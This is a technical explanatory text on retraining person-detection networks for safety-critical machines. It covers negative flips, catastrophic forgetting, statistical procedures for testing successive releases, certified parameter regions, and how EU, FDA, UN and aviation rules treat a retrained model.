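In that case the whole system could become less safe, because the motion detector also tends to miss people who keep still. If the detector caught 95 of the old version's 100 misses but catches only 68 of the new version's 80, the number of people missed by both channels rises from five to 12, even though the network itself misses a fifth fewer people.

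Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured negative flips in image classifiers. They trained one network on half the classes of ImageNet and a larger network on all of them. On the original classes, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images were negative flips, which the smaller network had classified correctly and the larger one got wrong. They then trained the larger network to imitate the smaller one where the smaller one was right and made other changes, which together reduced the negative flips to 3.79% and the error rate to 19.23%. These percentages do not apply to detectors, because classifying a photograph is easier to score than finding people in a hall, but the experiment shows that careful training can reduce negative flips without eliminating them.

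### Catastrophic forgetting

Retraining can also make a network lose an ability almost completely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the robot's makers retrain the network only on images from the night shift, it can start to miss people in daylight, because the new training data contains no daytime images that would correct those errors.

In *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026), researchers trained an existing detector further on new kinds of objects, without countermeasures against forgetting. Its average precision on the old kinds fell by 48 points, to zero. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting tends to be milder when the kinds of object stay the same and only the images change. That would favour the robot, which always looks for people.

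The exception is retraining on data that omits some of what the network was previously trained to detect. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, trained a detector to find drones in thermal images from three datasets, one after another. Almost all the drones in the third dataset were tiny. After training on it, the detector had lost 90% of its original score on the first dataset, and its ability to find large drones had collapsed during the first pass through the new images. The parameters had hardly changed. The similarity between the old and new sets was 0.987, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. An assessor therefore cannot infer from a small change in the parameters that the network's behaviour has changed little.

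Mixing 300 old images, chosen to cover four sizes of drone, into the new training data reduced the loss from 90% to about 46%. Picking the images at random within each size gave a loss of about 33%. Nguyen and colleagues ran each variant only once, so the difference between the two may be due to chance.

Even with a method to reduce forgetting, a detector can lose the most precision in the categories where it was already weakest. *STAR-IOD* (2026) presents such a method for detectors used on aerial photographs. Average precision still fell by 19.1% for harbours and 11.5% for bridges, on which the detector already performed poorly, but hardly changed for toll stations. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports that forgetting also affects the newer driving models that combine images with language.

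Retraining may make a network forget objects that the developers' own test set does not contain. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, took four detectors that had learned many everyday objects and retrained them on narrow tasks with 247 labelled images each. Accuracy on the new tasks rose. They then tested the detectors on 21,861 objects of kinds that the new labels did not include. The share of these objects that the detectors still drew a box around fell by 5 to 63 percentage points under a strict standard for the box's position. One detector dropped from 90% to 38% on one task.

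Losing coverage of other objects during retraining matters most for obstacle detection. A driverless train has to stop for a fallen tree even if the latest training data contained no trees. Bui and colleagues found two versions of one detector that had identical scores on the new task but differed by 11 points in their coverage of other objects, so the ordinary test could not have revealed this difference. Developers can measure the loss by running each new version on a second set of images that shows other objects. They can reduce it by averaging the parameters of the original and retrained networks, with a quarter of the weight on the original. Averaging recovered some coverage in every case tried and lowered the score on the new task by at most 2.5 points. The averaged network needs its own acceptance test because its parameters differ from those of both networks.

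The robot's makers still have all their old images, so they can train each version on old and new data together. This should prevent the worst forgetting, but it does not prevent negative flips. Ricci and colleagues still found them after training their larger network from scratch on the old and new classes together.

### Testing one release after another

If developers repeat the acceptance test for every new version, the risk that an inadequate one passes by luck grows with the number of versions, just as it does with the number of thresholds. If they test ten inadequate versions independently at the 5% level, they again have a 40% chance of approving at least one.

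A team that mostly submits good versions runs a smaller risk. But a team with a poor network could keep submitting slightly altered copies until one passed by luck, which would take twenty attempts on average. The Bonferroni correction would keep the total risk at 5% by dividing it among the releases, but developers rarely know how many releases there will be, and the correction makes every test stricter from the start. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two alternatives that also keep the total risk at 5%.

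In fixed-sequence testing, developers test the versions in order, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The chance of passing any inadequate version is at most 5%, because the first inadequate version has at most that chance of passing, and if it fails, no later version is tested. However, a good version can also fail by chance. If each good version fails one time in eight, as in the earlier example with 400 images, the chance that four good versions all pass is only 0.875⁴, or 59%.

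The fallback procedure, which *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) credits to a 2003 paper by Wiens, allows testing to continue after a failure. Developers divide the 5% significance level among the planned releases, so four equally weighted releases get 1.25% each. When a version passes, they add its whole significance level to the next version's share. When a version fails, its level is lost. In the example below, the second release fails.

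| Release | p-value | Level under fallback | Fallback | Fixed sequence (5% each) | Bonferroni (1.25% each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.25% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 8% | 1.25% + 1.25% = 2.5% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 3 | 1% | 1.25% | Pass | Not allowed | Pass |
| 4 | 2% | 1.25% + 1.25% = 2.5% | Pass | Not allowed | Fail |

Passing on the level is safe because the procedure limits the risk of approving *at least one* inadequate version. If the version that passed was adequate, approving it used none of that risk. If it was inadequate, the procedure has already approved one inadequate version, so approving another does not add to the risk.

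The stricter levels require only moderately more testing. To rule out a miss rate of 1% per entry, developers need about 300 entries without a miss at the 5% level, 370 at 2.5% and 440 at 1.25%. They can plan for an unlimited number of releases by halving the share each time. The tenth release would then need about 990 entries without a miss if the ninth had failed, and fewer if it had passed.

### Reusing the same test images

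Both procedures assume that developers did not use the test images to develop the version under test. This holds if every release is tested on new images. If the developers look at the people the last version missed, add similar images to the training data and run the same test again, the new version may pass because it has learned those scenes. This is another form of data leakage, and adjusting the significance level cannot correct it.

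Part of the guarantee still holds if someone else keeps the images and tells the developers only whether each version passed. There is then one possible network for the first release, two for the second, depending on whether the first passed, four for the third and eight for the fourth, or 15 in total. A Bonferroni correction for all 15 gives a level of 0.33%, which requires about 570 entries without a miss. The developers can use the same 570 for all four releases, whereas fresh images at the fallback levels in the table would take about 1,600. Each further release adds only about 70 entries, because it doubles the number of possible networks.

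Testing successive changes on the same cases without correcting for the reuse can let worse models pass, even if the developer sees only "pass" or "fail". Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tests 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases. The initial model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer kept changing the model in any direction that had passed. With an uncorrected 10% significance level for each test, at least one worse version passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated an improvement of at least 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while true performance had fallen by 0.025 on average. Corrected procedures kept the risk of passing any worse version at 10%.

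The standard correction also blocks many good updates. In a second simulation with 15 possible updates, most of them beneficial, it approved an average of two. Feng and colleagues, four of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, designed a procedure that approved an average of 5.5. Under this procedure, developers describe their planned updates to the model in advance, and the correction is milder as long as the actual updates resemble the plan.

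To improve the network, the robot's makers need to know which people it fails to detect, and a pass or fail result does not tell them. They therefore need one test set that they can study freely and another that an outsider withholds from them for approval testing. The withheld set will become outdated because it does not include people hired or work clothes introduced after it was collected.

The time needed to collect and label fresh data depends on the claim being tested. Recording 440 entries takes 44 hours at ten an hour. If annotators draw one box per entry at 229 seconds each, the time careful labelling took in the KITTI study, they need another 28 hours. Developers can do this for every release. A claim of one miss in a million entries needs three million entries without a miss, which would take one robot 34 years to record and annotators about 95 working years to label. For that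 claim, developers have to combine a smaller new test with an argument that the update did no harm.

### Keeping updates inside a certified region

Developers can support that argument by calculating in advance which changes are harmless. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region around the current parameters in which every network still meets a requirement, such as 90% accuracy on the old task. Any update that stays inside the region keeps this guarantee, whatever data the developers used.

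A single neuron shows how it works. Suppose it multiplies two inputs, 2 and 1, by the weights 0.5 and −0.3, and the network detects a person if the result is at least 0.3. The result is now 0.7. If each weight may move by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is

2 · 0.4 + 1 · (−0.4) = 0.4

The network detects this person with every combination of weights in that range. If the weights may move by 0.2, the lowest result is 0.1, and detection is no longer guaranteed. The weights may therefore move by about 0.13 in each direction. The calculation resembles the formal verification of a finished network, except that here the image is fixed and the parameters vary.

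For a whole network, a program repeats the calculation layer by layer for many test images. It gradually widens each parameter's range, and narrows the ranges again when the guaranteed accuracy falls below the requirement. Developers then retrain as usual, but after each step they reset any parameter outside its range to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a weight has an upper limit of 0.6 and retraining raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, they set it to 0.6.

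This avoids the repeated-testing problem for the old requirement, because a single certificate covers every version in the region. But the guarantee concerns average accuracy, so a new version can still miss people the old one detected, as long as it misses few enough in total. Developers have to test separately whether the update achieved its purpose, such as detecting people on the night shift.

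The experiments used small networks or small parts of larger ones:

| Task | Part of the network that the region covers |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising handwritten digits, two new digits at a time | The whole network: two convolutional layers (which apply small filters across the image) and one further layer |
| Recognising animals and vehicles in tiny photographs | Only the classifier on top of ResNet-18, a standard image network |
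| Detecting hate speech and judging sentiment in text | Only a final layer on top of a language model |

On the first two tasks, the method usually limited forgetting about as well as established methods that offer no guarantee, and sometimes better. However, the certified region can leave the network too little room to learn. In one test with digits, the network reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Using a sample of future data to identify which parameters the next task would need raised average accuracy to 73%. The method is therefore more useful for planned updates than for unexpected ones.

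A production detector is far larger than the digit network, which has fewer than 100,000 parameters and reads images of 784 pixels. Retraining the largest detector in the study by Bui and colleagues changes 155 million parameters, and the images for the street-scene detector described earlier have over a million pixels. This size adds computing time. The calculated ranges also widen with every layer, so the early layers of a deep network have almost no room to change. Those layers process basic features such as edges and brightness, which a network may have to relearn for a dark hall. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to networks that learn to control a machine by trial and error, and it also warns that the region may become too restrictive for larger networks.

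The number of test images also limits how precise the guarantee can be. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, developers must allow a margin of 1.2 percentage points between measured and true accuracy. Reducing the margin to one in 100,000 with the same formula would take about 15 billion images. For now, a certified region for the last layer of the robot's detector could protect a modest accuracy requirement, but not a proof that the detector almost never misses anyone.

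### Releasing a new version

In practice, developers combine several weaker checks. The first is a fixed set of recorded scenes that every version has to handle, including every miss they have corrected. Replaying drives past stopped school buses might have revealed the fault in Waymo's August 2025 update before its release. A set of 500 randomly chosen scenes has a 92% chance of containing at least one negative flip if the flip rate is 0.5%, but only a 5% chance if the rate is 0.01%. Developers also cannot use the fixed set to estimate the miss rate, because they know its scenes and have chosen many of them for their difficulty. A rule that allows no negative flips would reject the improved network in the earlier example, so developers have to judge how dangerous each flip is.

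Next, the new version can run silently beside the old one, receiving the same camera images while only the old version controls the arm. At ten entries an hour, 1,000 hours of operation give 10,000 entries. In the earlier example, the versions disagree about 120 people, so annotators can review 120 clips instead of 10,000. They would learn that the new version misses 20 fewer people, and which 50 people it misses that the old one detected. This review would not reveal the new version's total of 80 misses, because both versions miss 30 of the same people and so do not disagree about them. A silent trial can therefore compare the two versions but cannot establish how safe either one is. It also cannot show how workers react when the arm stops at different moments. The robot's computer must be able to run both networks without slowing down the one in control.

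A staged release puts the new version in control of a few robots first. Suppose an update causes one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours. If a hundred robots received it at once and ran day and night, about 17 such failures would occur in the first week. If one robot runs it for the first week and ten robots for the second, fewer than two failures are expected, and there is an 84% chance that at least one occurs before the release reaches the other robots. For a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours, still ten times the limit for performance level b, that chance is only 17%. Staging therefore limits the damage from a gross error if somebody notices the failures, but it provides little evidence about a subtle error. The first robots should also work in varied places, because a weakness in the dark will not show up in a hall without a night shift. The people beside these first robots bear the risk,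 so developers could run the arms more slowly at first.

If something goes wrong, developers can roll back to the old version, whose test results still apply because its parameters haven't changed. But the old version may no longer suit the factory. If developers retrained the network because the arm now has to stop for forklift drivers, rolling back removes that protection, and the arm may have to stay switched off until a better version is ready. The old network also needs its old detection threshold, preprocessing and monitor, and without versioned records a team could restore the right parameters but run them with the wrong settings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends versioning the description of what a component assumes and delivers, so that it changes along with the model, the training data and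 the operating conditions.

### Learning during use

All these checks need a version of the network that doesn't change while it is being examined. A network that learns during use may change during the 44 hours it takes to record 440 entries, so the last entry may test a different network from the first. If a hundred robots learn separately, they soon have a hundred different networks, and each may have forgotten something different. Rolling back is also harder because developers have to find out when the harmful change occurred.

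The network also needs correct answers to learn from, and no annotator is present to supply them. If it learns from its own output, it reinforces its own misses. A certified region is the only method described here that would suit this kind of learning, because its guarantee covers every set of parameters the network could reach. The guarantee would still not show that the network learned the right thing. It also depends on test images taken before the factory changed, and such changes are usually the reason for letting the network learn.

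## Legal approval of a changed model

A retrained network that passes every test may still need legal approval before installation. Suppose developers train a person detector on 100,000 images, then add 5,000 from the night shift and retrain it. The network structure, camera, computer, purpose and ODD stay the same. Whether the new version needs a new approval depends on the product that contains it and where the manufacturer sells that product.

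The laws discussed here refer to the effect of a change on safety or compliance, which developers know only after testing. None of them limits the share of new images in the training data. A limit of 5%, for example, would be of little use because small changes to a network can have large effects on what it detects.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if the product is covered by certain EU product laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment, and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. In a third-party conformity assessment, an independent organisation checks before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. Organisations that governments designate for this work are called notified bodies.

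The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, clarified the first condition. A component now has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component whose failure would endanger people also counts, whatever its purpose. A lift camera that keeps the doors from closing on someone is therefore a safety component, but one that only counts waiting passengers to shorten the queue is not, unless its failure could hurt somebody.

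The European Commission has drafted guidelines on these conditions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats "safety component" as the AI Act's own term, so the door camera could count as one even if lift rules define the term differently. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) says the draft also interprets the third-party condition broadly. Comments on the draft closed on 23 July 2026.

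### Substantial modifications and planned changes

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

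| Change to the lift's door camera | Substantial modification? |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining that the original assessment covered | No |
| Unplanned retraining, after which the network misses too many people | Yes |
| Unplanned retraining, after which the network still meets every requirement | Unclear |
| Unplanned use of the same network to identify residents | Yes, because the purpose has changed |

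The Act's wording does not settle the case in the third row, with 5% new images. The definition covers a change that affects compliance, but Recital 128, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, refers to a change that *may* affect compliance. Almost any retraining may do that. If only an actual effect counts, the developers could retest the network, find that it still exceeds its threshold and argue that its compliance is unaffected. But the test results behind the original approval no longer apply to the new parameters, so an authority could reply that retraining has affected the evidence of compliance, even if it has not affected compliance.

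CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, treats routine retraining on recent data as one of these unclear cases. It proposes that guidelines on substantial modification list typical changes that qualify and typical changes that don't, as existing guidance for medical software does. The Commission was still preparing these guidelines in June 2026.

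CERRE points out that when a new assessment is necessary, the EU's general guide to product rules does not require manufacturers to repeat tests of anything the modification leaves unaffected. For the door camera, the manufacturer could probably reuse the existing fault rate for the memory chips but would have to measure the miss rate again.

Manufacturers can avoid the uncertainty by planning the change in advance. The Act explicitly exempts changes to systems that keep learning after sale, as long as the provider determined the changes beforehand and the original assessment covered them. This exception does not apply to the door camera, which does not learn in use. However, the general definition also excludes every change that the provider planned in the original assessment, including retraining by the developers. A vague announcement that the network will be retrained from time to time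 should not be enough, since nobody could have assessed how the retraining would affect safety.

### What the digital omnibus altered

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, which now apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples of such products and notes that the new dates do not depend on whether technical standards are ready.

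The omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of the Act. Lawmakers received this amendment at short notice and disputed it for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, so a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under it, as the French organisation EUROGIP explains. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

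Cars, trains and aircraft were already in that part of the Act. The factory robot, the driverless train, the car's pedestrian detector and the pilot's traffic-detection system are therefore all outside the AI Act's rules on substantial modification. The Commission's list of provisions to carry over to machinery covers subjects such as data quality, accuracy, quality management and monitoring after sale, but it omits Article 43, which contains the explicit exception for predetermined changes. The robot's makers cannot assume that a plan acceptable under the AI Act would have the same legal effect under the machinery rules.

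For products that remain under the Act, a transitional rule could discourage safety fixes. A manufacturer that sells the first lift of a given type before August 2028 can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Retraining the door camera's network to detect more people might count as a significant change, and the manufacturer would then have to meet all the requirements. It could avoid them by keeping the worse network.

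### The Machinery Regulation and frozen models

The robot comes under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026, *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*). The older Machinery Directive is still in force in December 2026.

The new Machinery Regulation always requires a third-party assessment for six categories of machinery. According to the European Parliament's summary, one category is safety components that perform safety functions "using machine learning approaches" and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Another is machines with such systems built in. Locherer and colleagues point out that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act defines "self-evolving behaviour".

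This leaves open whether the categories include a frozen model, whose parameters never change after sale. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that they do, because a network evolves during training and the result appears in operation. Most machine learning components would then be covered.

The regulation's wording favours the view that a frozen model is not self-evolving. If every trained network were self-evolving, the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough. In a passage quoted by the consultancy IBF Solutions, the regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" that they can foresee when they place it on the market. A frozen model does not evolve after that date. Intertek's argument would arguably also cover an ordinary controller whose settings a program had optimised in the factory.

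The purpose of the rule supports Intertek's reading. Lawmakers wanted independent scrutiny of safety functions that nobody can check line by line, including those performed by a frozen network. If frozen models were excluded, the categories would also cover almost nothing, because ISO/IEC TR 5469 already advises against learning during use in any safety function. Retraining makes it even harder to separate frozen models from evolving ones, because the detector in the hall evolves if the developers install a new version every month, even though each version is frozen.

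| Is a frozen model "self-evolving"? | Detector sold separately | Detector built into the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Third-party assessment | Third-party assessment of the detector |
| No | The manufacturer can assess it alone only if harmonised standards cover it fully | The manufacturer can assess it alone |

The second row still restricts manufacturers. Devices that detect people are on a separate list in the regulation, and their manufacturers can do without a third party only if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. Intertek sells testing services and benefits from a broad reading, but manufacturers who rely on the narrow one may have to stop sales if an authority disagrees. Involving a notified body is safer until the Commission or a court settles the question.

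Locherer and colleagues describe the routes for third-party assessment, in which a notified body examines a sample of the product, audits the manufacturer's quality system or inspects each unit. If the notified body has examined a sample, the manufacturer must report any later change that may affect conformity, and the notified body must then extend the certificate to cover it. The manufacturer would almost certainly have to report retraining on 5% new images, because the retraining may alter the miss rate on which the certificate depends.

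Under the Machinery Regulation's own definition, a change to a robot already in a factory is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk enough that the machine needs new protective measures. Retraining could qualify if the new detector misses more crouching workers and the factory has to add a laser scanner, but not if the detector simply misses fewer people. Here too, someone has to test the new version before anyone can classify the change.

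### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for authorising changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

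A plan has three parts. The table applies them to a detector that stops a motorised X-ray arm when somebody is in its way.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Possible content for the X-ray arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retraining on new images from the same camera, with the same network structure and purpose |
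| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install each version, with acceptance criteria | At most 1% of people missed in every kind of lighting, on images the developers have never seen |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and how the manufacturer will control the risks | The network may lose people it used to detect, so reviewers examine every such case |

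The manufacturer could release the retrained detector without a new application if it stayed within the description and met every criterion. If the detector missed 1.2% of people in dim light, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan, even if it was better on average. A version for a new camera would need a broader plan or a new application.

The FDA authorised one of the first such plans in February 2020, almost three years before the new law, for Caption Guidance. This software shows medical staff how to move the probe when taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA highlighted the device's use of a change control plan in its January 2021 action plan for AI in medical software. The case shows that the procedure works for a network that interprets images. However, a nurse holds the probe and a cardiologist can judge the pictures, whereas nobody can correct the robot's detector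 in the half second before the arm must stop.

### Software updates for road vehicles

Countries that apply UN Regulation 156 approve how a manufacturer handles software updates. The regulation entered into force in January 2021, and in the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority or its technical service audits the manufacturer's software update management system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must be able to identify the software on each vehicle, protect updates against tampering and inform the owner. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must return to the old version or enter a safe state.

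Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any type-approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must contact the authority, which can extend the approval or require new tests. If it does not, the manufacturer records the reasons and installs the update.

If a retrained detector controls a car's type-approved emergency braking, the manufacturer would have good reason to contact the approval authority, because the network determines when the car brakes. But the manufacturer first decides for itself whether to do so. Any physical tests that followed would also reveal little about rare detection failures.

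The regulation therefore controls how software reaches the car much better than it controls what a new network has learned. The United States does not apply the regulation, and manufacturers there can install updates without prior approval, as Waymo did.

### Why aviation starts with frozen models

Early approvals in aviation cover only models that do not change in use. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA will begin with "learned" AI, whose training is over, rather than "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. EASA requires offline training, which also excludes models that adapt in use.

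One reason is that the evidence has to apply to one identifiable model, and a network that learns in use soon differs from the one the regulator examined. Regulators also have little experience with neural networks and want to gain it on functions where the model does not change.

A manufacturer can replace a frozen model with a retrained one. Under US rules for standard equipment, manufacturers can make minor design changes themselves, but they need a new authorisation for any change extensive enough to require a substantially complete new investigation. A network retrained on 5% new images could need a large part of the investigation repeated because every error rate was measured with the old parameters, even though the change looks minor in the design documents. The applicant and the regulator can agree in advance on a method for showing that retrained models comply, and use it each time.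 This would save negotiation, but each new model would still need its own results.

### One retrained detector, five sets of rules

| Regime and example | Status in December 2026 | After retraining on 5% new images | What the manufacturer can agree beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act: lift door | High-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2028 | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | The change itself, in the original assessment |
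| Machinery Regulation: robot | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Report to the notified body if it examined a sample, and probably an extended certificate | No dedicated procedure, although the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes |
| FDA: X-ray arm | In force | No new application if the version meets an authorised plan; otherwise one may be necessary | The changes and their acceptance criteria |
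| UN Regulation 156: emergency braking | In force in the EU and other participating countries | The manufacturer assesses the effect and contacts the authority if it concerns an approved system | The update process |
| Aviation: traffic detection | Agreed project by project | A design change with new evidence | The method of showing compliance |

All five regimes require developers to test the new version. In practice, they differ in whether anyone outside the company sees the results before the new version goes into use. Possibly nobody does if the change falls under an FDA plan or was planned in advance under the AI Act.

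### Fast fixes and untested behaviour

Supporters of advance agreement argue that strict re-approval can lead to deaths. If a network misses people in dim light and its developers have a better version ready, workers must keep working near machines that use the worse one until the review ends. Manufacturers may also combine fixes into one large annual update to save fees, which makes each update harder to test.

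Critics reply that approving a plan means approving behaviour that does not exist yet. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be. An update makes the first system more accurate and stays within its approved plan. But the update also changes what the risk scores mean, so the second system's alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed that system. The robot has the same weakness, because a retrained detector may miss the same people the motion detector misses.

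A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose 100 robots run day and night and the old network causes two dangerous failures per 100,000 hours. A good update lowers this to one, and a bad update raises it to ten. Suppose also that review takes six months and always identifies a bad update.

| Decision | Additional dangerous failures |
| --- | --- |
| Holding back a good update for six months | 4.4 |
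| Releasing a bad update and withdrawing it after one month | 5.8 |
| Releasing a bad update and withdrawing it after one year | 70 |

If the developers would notice a bad update within a month, immediate release causes fewer failures on average as long as the chance of a bad update is below 43%. If they would need a year, the chance has to be below 6%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the case for immediate release depends on noticing mistakes quickly. A person detector's mistakes are hard to notice because there is usually no record when it misses someone completely.

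Delay is also less dangerous when the operator can restrict the machine in the meantime. Waymo took its cars off freeways while it worked on their handling of construction zones. The robot's makers could slow the arm at night until the new version is approved, which would reduce the factory's output without putting anyone at higher risk. Being able to restrict the machine weakens the argument for skipping review, except where the restriction itself does harm, such as taking a diagnostic device away from patients who need it.

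Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the June 2026 update, which also shows the limits of releasing fixes without prior approval. An outside reviewer could have asked for the retest results missing from the recall report. But a review might not have predicted the later entries, because unusual closures are hard to anticipate in any test.

For the detector with 5% new images, a narrow plan seems better than either extreme. It should allow retraining only for the same camera, purpose and ODD, and set a limit on misses for each important situation. Someone outside the company should hold the test images and run them through the complete system, including the motion detector. The plan should also define when to withdraw a version. A suitable signal, suggested by Locherer and colleagues, is five consecutive frames in which the network misses a person, although another sensor would have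 to reveal the miss.

Simulations by Feng and colleagues suggest that such a plan can speed up approval without lowering the standard of proof, but the plan has to be specific. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define their original assessment, and manufacturers have an interest in defining it broadly. An assessor who accepts "retraining on additional data" without limits has approved in advance every version retrained this way, including those that miss people the first version detected.
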